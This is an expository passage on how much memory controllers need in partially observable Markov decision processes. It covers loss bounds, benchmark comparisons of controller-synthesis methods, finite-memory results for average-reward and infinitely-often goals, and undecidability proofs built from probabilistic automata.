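With B = 4 bits and N = 1,024 groups, the controller is wrong at least half the time. Multiplying this error probability by η, by the chance that such a situation arises at step t, and by γᵗ gives a loss that no B-bit controller can avoid. Losses from different steps add up.

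Fano's inequality works for any witness but is often loose. Here, memory has only 16 values, so the agent can name at most 16 of the 1,024 groups, and counting shows that it is wrong at least 98% of the time. Kutay and colleagues use counting in an example where they can find the loss exactly.

In that example, an object moves around a circle of K positions. At each step it moves by a random amount between −m and m. The agent sees the exact position at the start. At each later step, it sees the position with probability q and otherwise sees only how far the object has just moved. At every step the agent names a position and earns 1 if the answer is right. An agent with unlimited memory adds up the movements and is always right, so its value is 1/(1 − γ).

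When a B-bit agent sees only a movement, its answer depends on that movement and on one of 2ᴮ memory states. For a given movement, it can therefore give at most 2ᴮ different answers, while all K positions are equally likely. It is right with probability at most 2ᴮ/K. This happens with probability 1 − q at every step after the start, so the loss is at least

(γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ)) · (1 − 2ᴮ/K).

If 2ᴮ divides K, a simple controller loses exactly this much. It stores the remainder when the position is divided by 2ᴮ, which it can update without error after each movement. When it has to guess, it names one of the K/2ᴮ positions with that remainder. The remainder distinguishes nearby positions but not those a multiple of 2ᴮ apart. Using the same bits to store a rough location, such as which eighth of the circle the object is in, would be worse, because the agent couldn't always tell whether a small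 movement had crossed a boundary and would soon lose track.

With K = 64, q = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the best possible value is 20.

| Bits of memory | Loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 |

The agent with five bits is one bit short and loses 43% of the best value. Half of the achievable gain comes from the last bit, whereas in the radio channel the first few memory states bring nearly all the value. Discounting does not remove the loss, because the agent needs its memory at every step and not just in the distant future. As a share of the best value, the loss is γ(1 − q)(1 − 2ᴮ/K), so even with γ = 0.5 the five-bit agent loses more than a fifth.

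The exact formula requires every reading to arrive. If each reading goes missing with probability 0.1, the lower bound on the five-bit agent's loss falls to about 4.5, while the upper bound that Kutay and colleagues can guarantee for their controller rises to about 12.8. The true loss lies between the two.

### Evidence from benchmarks

Most practical processes fall between the radio channel and the circle in how well a finite controller can do. Kutay and colleagues tested controllers with two to four bits of memory on 11 standard problems. Their own method, RECAP, simulates the process and collects the beliefs an agent would hold just before each observation. For a controller with B bits, it picks at most 2ᴮ of these beliefs as memory states, and after every step the controller replaces its belief with the nearest stored one. RECAP chooses the stored beliefs by giving equal weight to the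 value the controller would lose by taking wrong actions and to how closely the stored beliefs match the real ones.

The comparison includes five other ways of choosing the stored beliefs, a window of recent observations that fits in the same memory, and a planner that keeps the full belief. Each figure is an average over 3,000 simulated runs.

| Problem | Bits | RECAP | Window | Full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
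| shuttle | 3 | 32.94 | 0.00 | 32.94 |
| 4x4 | 4 | 3.71 | 0.61 | 3.73 |
| query_s2 | 3 | 355.8 | 247.2 | 356.4 |
| network | 3 | 272.6 | −108.6 | 290.1 |
| 1d_noisy | 3 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| 4x5x2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 2.08 |

RECAP came within 1% of the full-belief planner on eight of the 11 problems. Among the limited-memory methods, it was best or tied for best on nine problems and second on the other two, though its 3-point deficit on the network problem is smaller than the statistical noise. Sixteen memory states were too few on 4x5x2, since RECAP earned less than a third of the full-belief value and every other limited-memory method earned less than a twentieth. The windows did badly on several problems, partly because so few bits can hold only the last few observations.

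The full-belief planner is itself approximate because it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, which adds an error of the same kind as the truncation bound. Kutay and colleagues prove an upper bound on RECAP's loss, but it doesn't cover these runs. The bound requires γΛ to be below 1, where Λ limits how much an observation can magnify an error in the stored belief. With the experiments' settings, Λ is at least 98, so the bound applies only to discount factors of about 0.01 or less. The good results are therefore evidence about these 11 small problems, without a general guarantee behind them.

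Even policies with no memory can do well. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, cite a 2023 study in which Cohen and Parmentier used integer programming to search for the best memoryless policies on a large set of benchmark problems. On 60% of the problems, the policy they found came within 20% of the optimal value. This is a much larger gap than the 1% that four-bit controllers often reach.

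Van Zuijlen and Antunes optimise policies that read only the current observation and the time, over a fixed number of steps. Changing the rule at one step changes the odds of each hidden state at later steps, and so changes what later observations imply about the state. Their algorithm therefore improves the rule for one step at a time and recomputes what has changed before it moves on, whereas with full observation an algorithm can improve the rules for all steps at once. Sweeping forwards through the steps and then backwards requires about half as much recomputation per improvement as always sweeping in the same direction. The policy's value never falls, but the algorithm may stop at a policy that is not the best, even though no change at a single step can improve it.

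Neural networks that act under partial observation are finite controllers too. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from step to step, and on a computer each number has a fixed number of bits. With 128 numbers of 32 bits, it has at most 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ memory states. A transformer that reads only the last k steps has finite recall, so it can't solve the corridor when the sign lies more than k steps back, however large the network is. A recurrent network has no such limit on distance, and Bakker's T-maze experiments showed that a recurrent network can learn to remember the sign's direction. But even when a network has enough memory, training may not find a good use for it.

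Proving anything about a network's behaviour is also hard. Some researchers extract small controllers from trained recurrent networks, but Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, note that this gives no formal guarantee. Their method, CPLUS, uses a planner that estimates by random simulation which action is best after a given history. A learning algorithm queries the planner on selected histories and builds the smallest controller consistent with the results. A program called a model checker then computes the exact probability that this controller meets the goal. If the probability is too low, the checker returns sequences of events in which the controller fails, and the learning algorithm looks for a point where the controller's action differed from the planner's.

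One example is a robot on a small grid that sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot stays put. The goal is to avoid the bad cells and the edge forever with a probability above 0.7. The method's first controller always moves right and soon leaves the grid. After one correction, the method finds a controller with four memory states that moves right three times and then goes up and down between two safe cells. It succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

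Chakraborty and colleagues compared their method with two existing tools. Paynt searches through controllers of increasing size, and Storm explores the reachable beliefs. They gave each method ten minutes per problem.

| Problem | Hidden states | CPLUS | Paynt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 50 steps right and then down | 154 | 53 memory states, 139 s | none found |
| Missing card, deck of 4 | 165 | 48 memory states, 12 s | 2 memory states, 0.2 s |
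| Missing card, deck of 5 | 306 | 118 memory states, 45 s | none found |
| Duplicate card, deck of 4 | 197 | 356 memory states, 225 s | none found |

In the card games, the player draws cards at random and must work out which card is missing from the deck or appears twice. CPLUS handled controllers with hundreds of memory states, while Paynt was much faster whenever one or two were enough. The size of the learned controller depends on which planner supplies the advice. To find the duplicate card in a deck of four, CPLUS needed only 108 memory states with advice from Storm, whose own policy covers 2,526 beliefs.

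On randomly generated grids, Paynt usually found a controller with a single memory state in a hundredth of a second or less. CPLUS met a safety threshold of 0.2 on all five of the largest grids but met 0.5 on none. Storm explored millions of beliefs on each of these five grids but found no policy with a positive guarantee. In the problem with a duplicate card in a deck of five, neither CPLUS nor Paynt found a controller in time, and Storm produced a policy over 19,603 beliefs that succeeds with probability 0.51.

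## Memory for long-run averages and for goals without discounting

Under discounting, a controller can ignore everything after some step T and still come close to the optimum. This fails for every T when the goal is the highest long-run average reward per step, because an average over an infinite run depends only on the rewards after step T.

The average reward of a policy is

E[lim inf (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n],

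where the lim inf is the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning, in case it never settles. Let v be the supremum of the average reward over all policies, for a given starting belief.

### Near-optimal averages with finite memory

Finite memory is still enough to get arbitrarily close to v. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto prove that for every finite partially observable process, every starting belief and every ε above 0, some finite-state controller has an average reward of at least v − ε. In a blind process, an eventually periodic sequence of actions achieves this.

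Their proof cuts an infinite policy into blocks and reuses finitely many of them. It is easiest to follow in a blind process. It begins with Venel and Ziliotto's earlier result that, in finitely many steps, the agent can bring its belief as close as it likes to some belief p* from which the best average is still v and a single action sequence σ achieves it. Under σ, the running average also converges to a number that depends only on the hidden state when σ began.

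Two states that are possible under p* belong to the same group if σ leads to the same long-run average from both. As σ runs, each group has a list of the states the process could be in now if it began in that group. No state is ever on two lists, because the rest of σ would then have to produce two different averages from the same state. Each state is therefore on one of at most |S| lists or on none, so there are at most (|S| + 1)^|S| ways to fill in the lists.

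The new policy follows σ for a block of n steps, with n large enough that, from any state on a group's list, the expected average over the block is at most ε below that group's long-run average. At the end of the block, the agent checks the current lists, jumps to the point where σ first had those lists, and follows σ from there for another n steps.

After a jump, the agent's belief may differ from the belief it had when it first reached that point of σ. This does no harm, because a process that began in one group is always on that group's list, so the total probability of each list never changes. Every block, and therefore the whole run, earns at least v − ε on average, apart from the small error in reaching p*.

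In a blind process, the current lists determine the next block and the lists after it, so the blocks eventually repeat. With observations, the lists depend on what the agent has seen, so the controller must remember the current lists and whatever has happened since the block began, which is still a finite amount. The block length n comes from a limit, so the proof doesn't bound the controller's size.

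Chatterjee and colleagues use a process with two states to show why the lists are necessary. The process switches state at every step, whatever the agent does. Action A earns 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and action B does the reverse. The process starts in state 1 with probability ¼, and the agent observes nothing. The agent should always choose the action that earns 1 in the likelier state, so it plays B, A, B, A and so on. This earns 1 at every step if the process started in state 2 and 0 at every step if it started in state 1, so the expected average is ¾. Each state is a group of its own and the two lists swap at every step, so two memory states are enough. A controller that remembered only which states are possible would get ½, because both states are always possible.

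The theorem also improves on the truncation bound when γ is close to 1. In *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille prove that (1 − γ)V* converges as γ approaches 1, and later work showed that the limit is v. A finite controller and the process form a finite Markov chain, so (1 − γ) times the controller's discounted value converges to its average reward. A controller whose average reward is within ε/2 of v is therefore within ε of the optimum for every γ close enough to 1, on a scale where the largest conceivable value is 1. The same controller works for all these discount factors, whereas the number of steps to plan for under the truncation bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

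### Why remembering the last k steps may not be enough

Chatterjee and colleagues also give a five-state process in which the best average is 5/6, but no policy with finite recall gets more than 1/2. The agent learns from a signal at the start which of two subsystems it has entered. After that, arbitrarily long stretches of actions and signals can be the same in both subsystems, even though they require different actions.

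A process of the same design shows the reason. The agent sees a sign that reads 1 or 2, each with probability ½. At every step after that, a lamp shows green or red at random, and the agent presses button A or button B. On green, A is correct. On red, A is correct if the sign read 1, and B if it read 2. The agent earns 1 per step until its first wrong press, which permanently breaks the machine. A controller that stores the sign in one bit has an average reward of 1.

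An agent that remembers only its last k steps, including its own presses, can usually work out what the sign said from what it pressed on the last red. Eventually, though, the lamp shows k greens in a row and then a red. The agent then remembers only k presses of A on green, so it presses A with the same probability q whatever the sign said. This situation keeps recurring, so if q is strictly between 0 and 1, the machine eventually breaks whatever the sign said. If q is 0 or 1, it breaks for one of the two readings. The average is therefore at most ½ for every k, half of what one bit of memory achieves.

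With discounting, the same window is nearly optimal. For k = 10, a red after ten greens takes an average of 2,048 steps to appear, and at γ = 0.95 the agent loses about 0.3% of the best value.

Yu and Bertsekas (2008) show in *On Near Optimality of the Set of Finite-State Controllers* that if the best long-run average is the same from every starting belief, then for every ε > 0 a single policy that uses only a bounded stretch of recent history is ε-optimal from all starting beliefs. The lamp example does not meet this condition, because the best average is 1 for an agent that has seen the sign and ½ for one that has not.

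The proof uses a policy's shortfall, which is the best average minus the average that the policy earns from a given belief. For this step, the policy's average means the highest level to which its running average keeps returning. The shortfall is a concave function of the belief, so its graph never falls below the straight line between two of its points, and under the condition it is never negative. Suppose there are two hidden states and a policy's shortfall is δ at a belief of ½. Its shortfall can't exceed 2δ at any other belief, because otherwise the straight line from there to the mirror-image belief would pass above δ at ½. A policy that is nearly optimal at one interior belief is therefore nearly optimal at every belief.

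Yu and Bertsekas then find a number of steps k and a policy whose average over k steps is close to the best from every belief. The agent follows that policy for k steps, forgets everything and starts again. The belief it would have held at the restart doesn't matter, because the policy does well from every belief.

If the condition fails, one controller may not suit all starting beliefs, even when each belief has a very simple controller that suits it. Yu and Bertsekas describe a process with two hidden states, each with a different best action. The state never changes, and observations give no information about it. If the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0, a controller's averages from the two states add up to at most 1, so from at least one state its average is at least ½ below the optimum. An agent that knows its starting state needs only one memory state. The theorem of Chatterjee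 and colleagues covers this process because it allows a different controller for each starting belief.

### A lock that may already be open

An exactly optimal policy can require infinite memory even when very simple policies are ε-optimal. Rosenberg and colleagues show this with a blind process that has two states, which we can picture as a lock that starts shut. The action "try" opens a shut lock with probability ½ and earns nothing. The action "collect" earns 1 if the lock is open and 0 if it is shut, and does not change the lock. An open lock stays open, but the agent never finds out whether it has opened.

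An agent that tries N times and then collects forever has an average reward of 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows, so v = 1. Under discounting, the same plan has value γᴺ(1 − 2⁻ᴺ)/(1 − γ), and the best N depends on γ.

| Discount factor | Best number of tries | Share of the largest conceivable value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 63.8% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 92.7% |
| 0.999 | 9 | 98.9% |
| 0.9999 | 13 | 99.9% |

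No policy is optimal for all discount factors γ close to 1. Suppose a policy collects at one step and tries at the next, and let y be the probability that the lock is still shut before these two steps. The policy earns an expected 1 − y at the first step. If it swapped the two actions, it would instead earn an expected 1 − y/2 at the second step, which is worth more once γ exceeds (1 − y)/(1 − y/2), and the rest of the run would be unaffected. A policy that was optimal for all γ near 1 could therefore never collect before a try. It would have to try forever and earn nothing, or stop after some number N of tries and earn an average of 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, which is less than 1. Randomising doesn't help an agent with full memory here either.

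Rosenberg and colleagues prove that a slightly weaker kind of policy always exists. For every finite partially observable process and every ε > 0, some policy is ε-optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1 and for all sufficiently long finite horizons. They measure ε on the scale of average rewards, so they multiply discounted values by 1 − γ.

For the long-run average alone, the lock has an exactly optimal policy. The agent tries at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and collects at all other steps. With probability 1 the lock eventually opens, and the share of steps spent trying tends to zero, so the average reward is 1. No finite controller can match this, because one that keeps trying forever does so at a positive share of the steps and loses that share of the reward, while one that stops has a positive chance of stopping while the lock is still shut.

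The agent can achieve an average of 1 using only its belief, but it has to randomise. When it believes the lock is still shut with probability 1/n, it tries the lock with probability 1/n. A deterministic policy that depends only on the belief fails because collecting leaves the belief unchanged, so an agent that collects once will collect forever. Under discounting, by contrast, some deterministic policy over beliefs is always optimal.

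The policy that waits longer and longer between tries is ε-optimal for every ε > 0. Rosenberg and colleagues left open whether every process has a single policy that is ε-optimal for every ε > 0.

The lock also shows that an agent may need unlimited memory to guarantee an average of 1 with probability 1, rather than an expected average close to 1. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, prove that if any finite controller gives this guarantee, then one with at most 2^(3|S| + |A|) memory states does. For a process the size of the lock, the limit is 256 states. If no controller within the limit gives the guarantee, no larger finite controller does either, but an agent whose memory grows without limit might still achieve it.

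### Waiting before an irreversible step

Reaching a goal state eventually, with no preference about when, is a special case of maximizing average reward. If the agent can never leave the goal state and earns a reward of 1 per step only there, its average reward is the probability of ever reaching the goal. So for every ε > 0, some finite controller comes within ε of the supremum of the achievable probabilities, but there may be no policy that attains it.

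Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, show this with a blind process taken from Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto's *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2022). The process starts unready. Each time the agent waits, an unready process becomes ready with probability ½, and a ready one stays ready. When the agent commits, a ready process moves to success and an unready one to failure. Suppose for now that both outcomes are permanent.

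An agent that waits n times and then commits succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The supremum is therefore 1, but no policy attains it, whatever its memory, because an agent that ever commits has a positive chance of doing so too early, and one that waits forever never succeeds. With the lock, an unnecessary try loses only one step's reward, so an agent can keep trying at ever longer intervals. Here an agent that commits too early can no longer succeed, and it gains nothing until it commits.

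To succeed with probability 0.999, a deterministic controller needs eleven memory states, ten for waiting and one for committing. A randomised controller needs only one. If it commits with probability p at every step, it succeeds with probability

(1 − p)/(1 + p),

which is 0.999 for p = 0.0005 and approaches 1 as p shrinks. At p = 0 it drops to 0.

If some policy reaches the goal with probability exactly 1, then a finite controller can too, although the number of memory states it needs may grow exponentially with the number of hidden states. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger prove this in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009). An exponential number is enough because the agent can act on the set of states that are still possible and ignore their probabilities. In the waiting process, waiting more than once improves the probabilities but doesn't change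 that set.

### Goals about what happens infinitely often

Some goals concern an entire infinite run, such as keeping a server answering requests forever. The waiting process becomes a problem of this kind if the agent starts a new round after each commitment, and the value of memory then depends on the consequences of a failure.

| After a success | After a failure | Goal | Finite memory | Unlimited memory |
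|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays there | stays there | succeed once | any probability below 1 | any probability below 1 |
| new round | stays there | succeed infinitely often | 0 | any probability below 1 |
| new round | new round | succeed infinitely often, fail finitely often | 0 | 1 |

The middle row is the process as Asadi and colleagues print it. It goes back to Baier, Bertrand and Größer, in *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata*. A probabilistic Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite word letter by letter, moves at random, and accepts if it visits certain states infinitely often. Such a machine is a blind process in which the letters are actions and the word is the policy. One of their automata succeeds, on a word that prescribes k₁ waits in the first round, k₂ in the next and so on, with probability

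(1 − λ^k₁)(1 − λ^k₂)(1 − λ^k₃)…,

where λ is the probability that one wait leaves the process unready. Let λ = ½. If the agent waits n + 1 times in the first round, n + 2 times in the next, and always adds one, its total risk of failure is at most 2⁻ⁿ. It can make this risk as small as it likes, but never zero.

A finite controller, whether deterministic or randomised, fails with certainty. To succeed infinitely often, it must begin infinitely many rounds, and therefore infinitely many in the same memory state. From that state, for some k, it has a positive chance of waiting k times and then committing. It can't observe the process, so this chance is the same when the process stays unready through all k waits, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Every round begun in that state therefore has the same positive risk of failure, and over infinitely many such rounds a failure is certain.

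For the last row of the table, a failure also leads to a new round, and the agent wants infinitely many successes but only finitely many failures. It waits once in the first round, twice in the second and i times in the ith. The expected number of failures over the whole run is

½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1,

and a number with a finite expectation is finite with probability 1. The agent never stops committing, so it also succeeds infinitely often. This policy therefore achieves the goal with probability 1. A finite controller achieves it with probability 0, because its risk of failure per round doesn't shrink, and it fails infinitely often if it keeps committing.

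Chatterjee and colleagues cite this contrast between 1 and 0 from the literature on automata. The process here reverses the goal of a second automaton in Baier and colleagues' paper, which accepts each word with probability either 0 or 1. That automaton accepts a schedule of waits exactly when the product above is 0, meaning that the failures never stop.

The successful policy needs very little memory at any given time, just one counter for the round and one for the waits within it. After a million steps the agent is in about its 1,400th round, so each counter fits in 11 bits. An agent that sees the state needs no memory. It waits until the process is ready, commits, and never fails. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger note that under full observation memoryless policies are enough for the whole family of goals that includes this one.

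Baier and colleagues prove that success can also depend on the exact transition probabilities. Suppose the agent waits once in each of the first two rounds, twice in each of the next four, three times in each of the next eight, and so on. The expected number of failures is the sum of (2λ)ⁿ over n ≥ 1. For λ = 0.49 this is 49, and the agent achieves its goal with probability 1. For λ = 0.5 the sum is infinite, and the agent fails infinitely often with probability 1. The agent could not tell for certain from any finite set of experiments which side of ½ the true λ lies on. Adding one wait per round is safer because it works for every λ below 1.

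Average reward differs from these goals in how it treats rare mistakes. Suppose an agent waits ten times in every round of the last process. A round takes 12 steps, including the commitment and the return to the start, and one round in 1,024 ends in failure. If every step earns 1 except a step spent in the failure state, the average reward is 0.99992, and more waits per round bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The same controller fails infinitely often, so it achieves the goal in the table with probability 0, and adding any fixed number of waits to each round doesn't change this.

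The block argument for averages relies on this tolerance. If each block falls short by ε, so does the whole run. When the goal allows only finitely many failures, a risk of ε in each of infinitely many blocks makes the agent certain to miss the goal. To avoid this, the agent must make the risk shrink from block to block, which takes a growing memory. Chatterjee and colleagues found the result for averages surprising because average reward looks like the harder problem in fully observable processes. In that setting, an efficient method turns goals about what happens infinitely often into average-reward problems, but nobody knows an equally efficient method for the reverse.

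## What can be computed

Every process has a finite controller whose long-run average reward is within ε of the best, but no algorithm can find such a controller for every process. For the two coins, no finite controller is optimal, but a short program quickly computes the best order. Over a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can always find an optimal finite plan, but the search may take too long to be practical.

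### Fixed horizons

If the agent sees the state, an algorithm that works backwards from the last step finds an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding such a policy is complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. It is therefore as hard as any other problem in P, and using many processors probably would not speed it up much. The problem is also complete for P for infinite horizons with discounted or average reward.

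"The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes" (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete when the state is hidden. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class. Polynomial memory is enough here because the algorithm can explore the possible histories one at a time and store only the current one. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem.

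A small logic puzzle with two clauses, "x or y" and "not x or not y", shows where the difficulty comes from. The process picks one clause at random without revealing it, sets y at random and shows y to the agent. The agent then sets x and earns 1 if the hidden clause is true. It can always earn 1 by setting x to the opposite of y, but if it had to set x before seeing y, it would earn 1 only three times in four on average.

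With more variables, the agent and chance take turns setting them. The agent can then always earn 1 exactly when a formula with alternating "for some" and "for every" is true, and deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. The process needs few states because it only tracks the secret clause, the current turn and whether the clause is true yet, but the agent may have to remember every value chance has set.

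In a blind process, the agent learns nothing as it acts, so in the puzzle it sets all the variables itself and looks for one assignment that makes every clause true. The finite-horizon problem for blind processes is NP-complete, where NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Here the solution is a list of actions, and an algorithm can compute its value in polynomial time.

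### A blind process that checks a computer's work

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that several questions about partially observable processes with an infinite horizon are undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers every case correctly in finite time. Their proof adapts a result on probabilistic finite automata.

A probabilistic finite automaton works like a probabilistic Büchi automaton but reads a finite word, and it accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state. The string-existence problem asks whether there is any word that the automaton accepts with probability above a threshold λ. In symbols, it asks whether some choice of letters gives

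bᵀM₁M₂…Mₘf > λ,

where b lists the starting probabilities, Mᵢ is the transition matrix of the ith letter, and f has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state.

Like a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton is a blind process whose actions are letters. An algorithm that could find the best plan for every blind process could therefore solve the string-existence problem.

Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, traces the first proof that no algorithm solves the emptiness problem to Nasu and Honda in 1969, although most later authors credit a 1971 book by Azaria Paz. He also gives a version of Condon and Lipton's 1989 proof, which is more useful for planning. For any computer program, that proof constructs a blind process in which the agent can succeed if and only if the program halts.

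The program runs on a two-counter machine, which has finitely many internal states and two counters. At each step the machine checks which counters are zero, may raise or lower each counter by 1, and changes its state. Such a machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can, so its halting problem is undecidable.

The agent's task is to write out a complete run of the machine, one symbol per action. If the counters are at 3 and 2 and the machine is in state q, the agent writes 00011q, then writes each later step the same way until the machine halts. With finitely many hidden states, the process can check that the run starts with empty counters, that each change of state follows the rules, and that the run ends in the halting state. But it can't count arbitrarily high, so it can't always check exactly that a counter changes correctly between steps, for example from 1,000 zeros to 1,001.

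To check whether two blocks of lengths i and j are equally long, the process tosses coins that the agent never sees.

- It tosses a red coin twice for each symbol in the first block and an orange coin twice for each symbol in the second.
- It tosses a blue coin and a green coin once each for every symbol in either block.
- If red or orange lands heads every time, and neither blue nor green does, the verdict is "different".
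- If blue or green lands heads every time, and neither red nor orange does, the verdict is "same".
- In all other cases, there is no verdict.

The process also tracks i − j modulo 12 and outputs "different" whenever i − j is not a multiple of 12.

If the blocks are equal, the process tosses every coin 2i times, so the two verdicts are equally likely. If i = 10 and j = 22, it tosses the red coin 20 times but the blue and green coins 32 times each. A run of 20 heads is far more likely than a run of 32, so "different" is at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely as "same". The same lower bound holds for any two unequal blocks. Both verdicts are very rare when the blocks are long, but the process only has to keep track of which coins have landed heads on every toss so far.

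A run of m steps takes 2m comparisons. The process marks the run "correct" if every comparison comes out "same", marks it "incorrect" if every comparison comes out "different", and otherwise leaves it unmarked. For a true run the two marks are equally likely, but for a false run "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct".

Marks are rare, so the agent has to write out the run repeatedly. The process moves permanently to a success state at the first "correct" mark, or to a failure state if ten "incorrect" marks come first. If the machine halts, an agent that repeats the true run forever succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, which is above 0.999. If the machine never halts, there is no true run, and the agent succeeds with probability below 0.005 whatever it writes.

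An algorithm that could distinguish these two cases would solve the halting problem, so none exists. When the machine halts, a controller with one memory state per symbol of the run is nearly optimal. A small finite controller can therefore be nearly optimal even though no general method can determine whether such a controller exists.

The problem can be undecidable even when the automaton is fixed and only the starting probabilities vary. Rote describes an automaton with 11 states and 53 letters for which no algorithm can tell, from the starting probabilities, whether it accepts at least one word with probability above ¼.

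### What follows for each kind of reward

The construction applies directly to the probability of reaching a goal. It also covers average reward, because reaching a goal is a special case of that objective. In both cases, no algorithm can approximate the best value or compare it with a threshold.

*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) states the known result that no algorithm can approximate the probability of reaching a goal, even within a fixed error of 1/3. Rote's construction gives a stronger limit. By changing the number of marks and the 12 in the coin test, he can bring the two success probabilities as close to 0 and 1 as he likes, so no algorithm can guarantee any error below ½. Always answering ½ already guarantees an error of at most ½.

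A positive cost on every step can make approximation possible again. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) studies an agent that must reach a goal with probability 1 at the lowest expected cost. If all costs are positive, an algorithm can approximate the lowest cost, though it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. If costs may also be negative, approximation is undecidable. The two-coin example, with a cost of 1 per flip, falls under the positive-cost case.

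### Why discounting only half helps

Madani and colleagues list exact comparison of a discounted value with a threshold among their undecidable problems. An algorithm can still approximate the value to any precision by planning for enough steps and ignoring later ones.

To see this, take any automaton and let the agent earn ½ for every letter it writes. At any time it may choose to "check", which earns 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 if not. After the check, the agent earns ½ per step forever, whatever it does. A plan that writes a word w of m letters and then checks is worth

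½/(1 − γ) + γᵐ(P(w) − ½),

where P(w) is the probability that the automaton accepts w. A plan that never checks is worth ½/(1 − γ). The optimal value is therefore above ½/(1 − γ) exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above ½, and no algorithm can always tell whether it does.

The gain from checking can be extremely small. Rote estimates that if the machine halts after m steps, the agent may have to repeat its run about 5 × 4^(m²) times to have a good chance of a "correct" mark. For m = 10, that is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ repetitions. At γ = 0.95, the gain from checking after so many steps has more than 10⁵⁸ zeros after the decimal point. An approximation algorithm can safely ignore a gain this small, but an exact comparison has to account for it.

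An algorithm can still confirm that a value is above a threshold by computing it more and more precisely until the estimate exceeds the threshold by more than its margin of error. If the value equals the threshold, the algorithm never stops, as with two tied actions. Computer scientists call a problem recursively enumerable if some program can confirm every yes answer but may run forever when the answer is no.

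Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, report the same pattern for a wider class of processes, in which an opponent chooses the transition probabilities within given limits. Discounted values can be approximated, but whether a value exceeds a threshold is undecidable, though recursively enumerable. As of October 2026, nobody had settled whether the threshold question is decidable for an agent that maximises Pitera and Stettner's risk-adjusted value.

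Finding just an optimal first action is also undecidable. Suppose the agent's first action, left or right, takes it to one of two blind processes of the kind just described. For a given program, we can build them so that the left one is worth more than ½/(1 − γ) exactly when the program halts and prints 0, and the right one exactly when it halts and prints 1. If some algorithm always named an optimal first action, we could write a program that runs this algorithm on the process built from the program itself, and prints 1 if the answer is "left" and 0 if it is "right". Printing 1 makes "right" the only optimal action, and printing 0 makes "left" the only one, so the algorithm would be wrong either way.

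Rote's fixed automaton also gives a single discounted process for which no finite controller can be optimal from every starting belief. In this process, the letters earn ¼ instead of ½, and γ is rational. If an optimal finite controller existed, the best value from any belief would be the largest of finitely many weighted averages of known rational numbers. A program could compute that value exactly and compare it with ¼/(1 − γ), which would decide the undecidable problem for that automaton.

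### Searching for a good average

For long-run averages, even the approximate problem is undecidable, but it is recursively enumerable. Suppose we know that the best average v is either at least x + ε or at most x − ε. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a program can list all finite controllers, compute the average reward of each, and stop when it finds one above x. If v is at least x + ε, the finite-memory theorem guarantees that the program will eventually find such a controller. If v is at most x − ε, no controller exceeds x, so the program runs forever, and checking finitely many controllers never rules out a later success.

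With discounting, an algorithm can stop because truncation also gives it an upper bound that approaches the true value.

The best average over n steps also converges to v as n grows, as Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) recall in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*. But no algorithm can work out in general how large n must be for that average to be close to v. By Rote's estimate, a process built from a machine that halts after ten steps can have a best average near 0 over 10⁵⁰ steps but above 0.999 in the long run.

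This also means that no computable function of the process and ε bounds the number of memory states needed for an ε-optimal average. If one did, a program could try every deterministic controller up to that size and take the best, and so approximate v, which is impossible. Under discounting, the truncation bound is such a function, although the sizes it gives are usually far too large.

### Searching among small controllers

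The problem becomes decidable if we fix the size of the controller in advance. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) collects results for the discounted case. Each row of the table concerns whether some controller of the given kind reaches a target value.

| Kind of controller | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Repeat one action forever | polynomial time |
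| Deterministic and memoryless | NP-complete |
| Deterministic, with a limited number of memory states | NP-complete |
| Randomised, without memory or with a limited number of memory states | NP-hard, in PSPACE |

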